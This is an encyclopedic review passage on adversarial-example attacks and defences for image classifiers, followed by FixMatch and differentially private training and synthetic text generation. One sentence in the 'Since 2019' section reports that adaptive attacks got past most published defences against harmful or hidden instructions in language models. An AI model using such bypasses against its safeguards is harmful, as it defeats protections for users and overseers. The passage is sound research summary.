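The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was harder to fool. Momentum attacks computed on Inception v3 succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues then attacked six other networks at once by averaging their logits, which raised the success rate to 23.3%, compared with 9.9% for the basic iterative method. For the contest, they included the released network itself among the eight they attacked. Their entry fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' baseline, the fast gradient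 sign method. Targeted attacks, which try to force a particular wrong answer, remained much harder. The team's targeted attack succeeded 40.2% of the time, and every targeted attack in the contest failed completely against at least one defence.

The winning defence puts a second neural network in front of the classifier to estimate the adversarial noise and subtract it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained this network to restore the original pixels. At ε = 16 it removed more than half of the pixel error but did not help at all against attacks computed on the classifier, which got 13.8% of images right with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. The little noise that remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier. They therefore trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's response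 instead:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised one, and f_l is the output of a late layer of the classifier, such as its logits.

Liao and colleagues reported good results against what they called white-box attacks, but they had computed those attacks on the classifier alone, as if the attacker did not know about the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that the attacks should be called "oblivious". In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. At ε = 4, a quarter of the contest's maximum, accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the model give any answer they chose. They needed no new technique because the denoiser is a neural network with usable gradients.

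The contest's fourth-placed defence had a similar gap in its testing. It smoothed each image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, before passing it to several adversarially trained networks. Its designer, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, computed attacks on four such networks without the filter. The attacks caused 100% error without the filter and 39% with it. Berdibekov acknowledged that this was not quite a white-box test. During the contest, other teams developed smoother perturbations that could fool such defences 50% to 60% of the time.

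### Adversarial logit pairing

In early 2018 no published defence for ImageNet classifiers offered much protection against iterative white-box attacks. Training on PGD examples had worked on small data sets, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried it with 53 machines for about six days and proposed an addition to the training loss:

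$$J(\mathbb{M}, \theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\, f(\tilde{x}^{(i)};\theta)\big)$$

J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch M of m images for a network with weights θ. The new term measures the distance L between the network's logits for each clean image x and its adversarial version x̃, and λ controls how much this term counts. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to classify both a photograph of a cat and its altered copy as cats. Pairing also trains it to produce nearly the same logits for the copy as for the original. Kannan and colleagues hoped that this would lead the network to rely on real features, such as the position of the ears, and ignore the perturbation.

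"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported Inception v3's accuracy under the most damaging of the paper's white-box attacks, with ε up to 16, as 27.9% with pairing, 3.9% with PGD training alone and 1.5% with the one-step adversarial training of 2016. Accuracy on clean images was 72%. The attacks were all targeted, and none took more than ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that the Google team had released with its code. The attack in the evaluation program took 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy sharply. They also ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps at ε = 16. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and put 98.6% in the class that the attacker had chosen. Damaging changes still existed, but the attack needed more steps to find them because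 pairing had made the loss around many images bumpier.

Kannan and colleagues accepted this result for the released network, but replied privately that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released and were now investigating. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that the released network had also learned to classify from clean images only, whereas the Google paper mainly recommended combining pairing with PGD training on half of each batch. The 0.6% therefore does not directly refute the 27.9%, but outsiders could not check the higher figure.

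Mosbach and colleagues tested the recommended combination on smaller data sets. They searched for the most effective step size, took up to 400 steps and restarted the attack from many random points, 10,000 of them on MNIST and 100 on the other data sets. The table shows the accuracy that remained on 1,000 test images:

| Data set and ε | Half of batch adversarial, without pairing | Half adversarial, with pairing | Whole batch adversarial, without pairing | Whole batch adversarial, with pairing |
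|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 76.5 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16 | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing added three or four points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet when half of the batch was adversarial. When the whole batch was adversarial, pairing made no clear difference on those two datasets and seemed to do slight harm on MNIST. With 1,000 images, a gap of one or two points may be chance. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains came from real robustness or just from a loss surface that was harder for their attack to search.

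They found clearer failures among the methods in the same Google paper that take less computation and don't use adversarial examples in training. One of these, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. On MNIST, a model trained this way kept 70.6% accuracy under PGD with the usual settings but only 5.0% under the strongest version of the attack.

A network trained with pairing can be a useful source of attacks on other networks, whether or not pairing makes it robust. In the Google paper, Kannan and colleagues used such a network for a transfer attack that reduced the black-box accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. Tramèr and colleagues had tested that defence with attacks from networks that had undergone little or no adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues suggested that networks trained on iterative attacks produce perturbations that transfer better.

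### Rules for testing a defence

In February 2019, Kurakin and eight other researchers published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which gives advice drawn from such failures. The group included Nicholas Carlini and Anish Athalye, known for breaking defences, and Aleksander Madry, known for building them. The paper begins with the threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Researchers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, then design an attack for that particular defence and run it through the whole system. Testing the winning denoiser this way would have exposed its weakness before the contest.

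Several rules concern how strong the test attack should be. The fast gradient sign method should never be the only attack, and testing with the attack used in training is likely to overstate robustness, as happened with the one-step training of 2016. An iterative attack should run until more steps stop helping. The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds on more images. At ε = 8 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to need up to 100 or even 1,000 small steps, so the ten steps used for logit pairing at ε = 16 were probably far too few. There is also little point in assuming that an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying random starting points, which can matter a great deal, as the results on logit squeezing show.

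Other checks look for results that should be impossible:

- An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack.
- An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not. The ImageNet network of 2016 failed this check, because one-step attacks from other networks hurt it more than its own.
- A larger ε should never make the attack less successful. The CIFAR-10 network that classified more images correctly at ε = 16 than at ε = 2 should have aroused suspicion on this ground alone.
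- With a large enough ε, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing. If every pixel value can change by half of the full range, the attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square.

When a result violates one of these rules, the likely cause is a faulty attack or gradient masking. Attacks that do not use gradients, and attacks transferred from a similar network, can help show whether masking is the cause.

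The designers of the contest's random resizing and padding reasoned that an attacker cannot know which transformation the defence will apply to a given image. Carlini and colleagues reply that an attacker can average over many random draws to look for a change that works across them, much as the printed turtle fooled a classifier from many viewpoints. Kannan and colleagues had already noted that other researchers had broken defences that use randomness at test time.

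The recommended way of scoring is also stricter than the contest's worst case. Carlini and colleagues count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

Suppose one attack fools a defence on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. The contest's worst-case score would be 50%. But an attacker who chose the right attack for each image would always succeed, so this formula gives 0%.

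Finally, researchers should release their code and the exact model they tested, which would have settled the dispute over logit pairing. Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by the list alone. A useless defence might pass every check, and some of the best known at the time did not.

Shared software makes such testing easier but does not ensure that people do it well. Kurakin contributed to CleverHans, a library of standard attacks that was used in both the original logit pairing paper and the retest by Mosbach and colleagues. Mosbach and colleagues measured much lower accuracy, largely because they chose stronger settings for the attacks. Kurakin also helped organise the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Unlike the 2017 contest, it let attackers query the defended models, and it scored each model by the size of the change needed to fool it.

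### Since 2019

Training on iterative attacks eventually worked on ImageNet. In 2019 a group including Cihang Xie, whose team had entered the random resizing defence in the contest, trained a network on 30-step PGD examples. It kept 42.6% accuracy under a targeted white-box attack of 2,000 steps at ε = 16, which suggests that the previous year's 3.9% came from how the Google team had trained its network, not from a limit of the method. Later work has mostly defended against smaller perturbations. By 2024 the best ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, kept about 60% accuracy under strong attacks at ε = 4.

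Many other defences continued to fail, even after their designers had begun to test them with attacks tailored to each defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the designers of these defences had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have broken them all. The same problem has since appeared in language models. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to twelve published defences against harmful or hidden instructions and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

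## Later work on learning from few labels and on privacy

After 2019, much of Kurakin's work shifted from attacks to training data. He studied how well a classifier can learn when only a few of its training images are labelled, and how to prevent a trained model from leaking the private records it was trained on.

### FixMatch

Labelling pictures takes time and sometimes an expert, as with medical scans, but unlabelled pictures are often easy to collect. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), which Kurakin co-wrote, combined two older ideas. Pseudo-labelling treats the model's own prediction as if it were the true label. Consistency regularization trains the model to give similar answers for randomly altered versions of the same picture, much as adversarial logit pairing did for versions altered by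 an attacker.

For each unlabelled picture, FixMatch makes two copies. It alters the first lightly, by shifting it up to an eighth of its width or height and sometimes flipping it. It distorts the second heavily and blanks out a patch. The model then classifies the light copy. If it gives its first choice a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the picture's label, and the model learns to give the same label to the heavily altered copy. Otherwise the algorithm ignores the picture for that step. The full loss is:

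$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\, p_m(y\mid \alpha(x_b))\big) \;+\; \lambda_u\,\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\, H\big(\hat q_b,\, p_m(y\mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss H on B = 64 labelled pictures x with true labels p. The second covers μB = 448 unlabelled pictures u. α is the light alteration, 𝒜 is the heavy one, and p_m gives the model's class probabilities. For the lightly altered copy, q is the set of class probabilities and q̂ is the most probable class. The factor in front of the second H is 1 if the probability of q̂ reaches the threshold τ = 0.95 and 0 otherwise, and λ_u = 1 weights the two terms equally. A picture classified as a frog with 97% confidence is therefore used in training as a frog, while one at 80% adds nothing to the loss. Few pictures pass the threshold early in training,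 and more do as the model improves.

On CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40, or four per class. Its predecessor ReMixMatch (2019), by many of the same researchers, had reached 93.73% with 250 labels. ReMixMatch trained the model to match its predictions for several heavily altered copies of an image to its prediction for a lightly altered copy, and steered the predictions towards the true class frequencies. When Sohn and colleagues reran ReMixMatch in their own code, it scored 94.56% with 250 labels, so FixMatch's main advantage at that number of labels was simplicity. With 40 labels, ReMixMatch scored 80.9%, but both methods' results varied by several points depending on which images had labels. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, ReMixMatch did better than FixMatch until the team added ReMixMatch's frequency adjustment to FixMatch.

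The heavy alteration was essential. When the team replaced it with a second light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. The choice of labelled pictures also mattered. With one random labelled picture per class, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. With the most typical picture of each class, median accuracy was 78%, and with outliers the model learned nothing. *DoubleMatch* (2022) says that FixMatch had a big impact on the field but closely resembles UDA, a slightly earlier and more complex method that already used a confidence threshold.

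AdaMatch (2021) extended the approach to cases where the unlabelled pictures come from a different source than the labelled ones. According to Google Research, it nearly doubled the previous best accuracy on DomainNet, a standard test of this problem.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A model can memorise parts of its training data. An attacker may then be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data, which researchers call membership inference, or even recover the record itself. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide that Kurakin co-wrote, define it for a randomised algorithm 𝒜, such as a training procedure:

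$$P[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The data sets D and D′ are identical except that one contains an extra record, and S is any set of possible results. Here ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and is unrelated to perturbation size. The factor e^ε is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, so smaller values of ε protect privacy better. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Researchers normally set it below one divided by the number of records.

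Someone must also decide what counts as a record. If a user has contributed 500 messages, a guarantee for each message is much weaker than one that covers all 500 together.

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training data, but it is not a defence against altered inputs at test time. Its definition compares models trained on slightly different data, whereas an adversarial example changes the image shown to a model that is already trained. An attacker may therefore fool a privately trained classifier as easily as any other. Differential privacy also does not establish whether people agreed to the use of their data.

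In its best-known recommendation, the guide treats values of ε up to 1 as strong protection, values up to 10 as a reasonable target for neural networks, and anything higher as weak. Critics consider the middle range far too generous. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares ε = 8 to a survey that randomises answers to protect respondents but records the true answer 99.97% of the time. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that the maximum accuracy of a membership inference attack is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, barely above chance, but exceeds 99% above ε = 7.

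These ceilings assume an attacker who already knows nearly all the training data. The same paper cites Lowy and colleagues (2024), who found that models with ε of 7 or more can still resist existing attacks. But the case for ε = 10 then depends largely on tests against known attacks, and such tests had repeatedly misled designers of defences against adversarial examples.

### Private training on ImageNet

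The usual method of private training, DP-SGD, modifies ordinary gradient descent. At each step the algorithm draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient for every example. It then shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise in proportion to C:

$$g = \sum_{d\in \text{batch}} \nabla\ell(\theta; d)\cdot\min\Big\{1,\frac{C}{\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta; d)\rVert_2}\Big\} + \mathcal{N}\big(0,(\sigma C)^2\big)$$

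Here ℓ is the loss, θ is the model's weights, and σ sets the amount of noise. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.4 is unchanged. So no example can move the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size.

Every training step still reveals a little information, so an accounting procedure adds up the privacy loss, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Drawing each batch at random reduces this loss because any given example is absent from most batches. For a fixed ε, longer training requires more noise at each step.

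Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022) tried private training on ImageNet in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, when most research in the area used much smaller data sets. They replaced batch normalization because it mixes information between examples, which breaks the privacy analysis. Simply switching to DP-SGD gave a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, only 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2. The larger ResNet-50 reached 5.0%, probably because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight and a larger network has more weights.

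Better settings and longer training raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.6% at ε = 10. The team then pretrained the model without privacy on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million pictures of landscapes and buildings. They froze most of its layers and trained the rest privately on ImageNet, which raised accuracy to 40.7%. Increasing the batch size from 4,096 to 65,536 images spread the noise added at each step over more examples and raised the final accuracy to 47.9% at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

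The abstract compares this with 75% for the same network without privacy, but the paper's measurements are 70.8% for ResNet-18 and 75.3% for ResNet-50. The gap is therefore about 23 points, whereas the adversarial training of 2016 reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. The true privacy loss was also somewhat higher than the stated ε, because the team did not count the trials it ran on the private data to choose its settings.

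A few months later, Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, narrowed the gap with much more pretraining. They started from a large vision transformer trained on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of four billion images, and retrained only its last layer on ImageNet. A single step using the whole data set was enough to reach 81.7% accuracy for every ε they tried between 4 and 10, again with δ = 10⁻⁶. This was seven points below the same model's best result without privacy, 88.7%.

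Starting the last layer at zero was crucial, because with the usual random starting weights the private model did no better than guessing. In this study, larger pretrained models lost less accuracy to privacy than smaller ones, the reverse of what the team had seen with the two ResNets.

The improvement depends on treating the JFT images as public. The privacy guarantee covers only the ImageNet photographs, so people whose pictures are in JFT get no protection. The guarantee would also fail for any ImageNet photograph that appeared in the pretraining data, so the researchers removed duplicates first. A hospital with unusual scans may have no comparable public dataset to pretrain on, although the Places365 result suggests that the match need not be close.

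### Two ways to make private synthetic text

A privately trained classifier performs only one task, so an organisation may instead want to share a data set that others can use for any purpose. One way is to generate artificial text that resembles the original data. If the text is generated privately, the privacy guarantee holds however people later use it, because further processing cannot undo the guarantee.

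Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, trained the language model itself privately. They took a model with 8 billion weights, trained it with DP-SGD on real film reviews, business reviews or news articles, and had it write new ones for each label, such as "negative". They then trained an ordinary classifier on the artificial texts and tested it on real ones. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a small pretrained language model, at ε = 1, except in the first column of results:

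| Data | Real text, no privacy | Real text, private training | Synthetic text, all weights trained | Synthetic text, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 93.7% | 88.6% | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| Yelp business reviews | 97.6% | 94.3% | 84.1% | 95.5% |
| AG News articles | 93.7% | 89.8% | 65.7% | 89.4% |

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 20 million. Without privacy, training all the weights worked about as well, so LoRA's advantage in private training probably comes from the noise, which does less harm when fewer weights are trained. With LoRA, training on synthetic text matched or beat private training on the real text. This is surprising because synthetic text has to serve every possible use, but it also benefits from the large model's pretraining.

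Pretraining can undermine the privacy guarantee if the pretraining text includes some of the private data. Earlier studies had used GPT-2, whose training data included some of the supposedly private reviews. Kurakin and colleagues therefore removed from their pretraining text every passage of 50 or more tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in the private data sets.

The second route leaves the language model unchanged and protects only its next-word predictions. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, again with Kurakin, gave a model about 250 prompts at once, each containing a different private text and asking for something similar. For every next token, the algorithm limits the logits z from each prompt to the range from −c to c, averages them, and draws one token at random:

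$$x \sim \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{s\,\tau}\sum_{z}\mathrm{clip}_c(z)\Big)$$

With s = 250 prompts and c = 10, one private text can shift a token's average score by at most 10/250 = 0.04. The randomness of sampling hides a shift this small, so no extra noise is needed. Setting the temperature τ to 2 makes the sampling more random than usual.

Each token drawn this way weakens the privacy guarantee. By the paper's simpler formula, 100 tokens from one group of prompts give an ε of about 1.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and 1,000 tokens give about 3.5. Different groups contain different private texts, so their privacy losses do not add up. The algorithm also limits privacy loss by getting a second prediction from the model without any private text. When this public prediction is close to the private one, the algorithm uses the public one, with no privacy loss for the token itself. This works especially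 well for structured records, where much of the text is predictable punctuation and field names. At ε = 1, using public predictions raised the number of film records from 94 to 893 and the share with a valid format from 74% to 93%.

Earlier private prediction methods had produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels. Amin and colleagues produced between 2,500 and 200,000, enough to train a classifier, although the best private training still gave better results. Their generator had 2 billion weights against 8 billion for private training, so the difference may partly reflect model size. With only about 1,000 private texts, private prediction gave more useful examples than private training.

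The choice therefore depends on how much data and computing power is available. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) agree in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide with Kurakin among its fifteen authors. They conclude that private fine-tuning gives the best text when there is enough data and computing power. They also warn that synthetic data is not private merely because it is synthetic, and recommend testing it for leaks before use.

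### Language models trained privately from the start

Both routes protect only the data added after pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security", because its original training data remains at risk. Google trained the VaultGemma model, a language model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy throughout, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. Anyone can download VaultGemma. It still performs less well than comparable models trained without differential privacy.

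*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured one part of that gap with FactScore, the share of a text's factual claims that a reference source supports. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 27.7% for the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 from 2019. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%) and below Gemma 3 (50.4%). Privacy may not explain the whole difference from Gemma 3, because VaultGemma shares its training data with an earlier generation of models.
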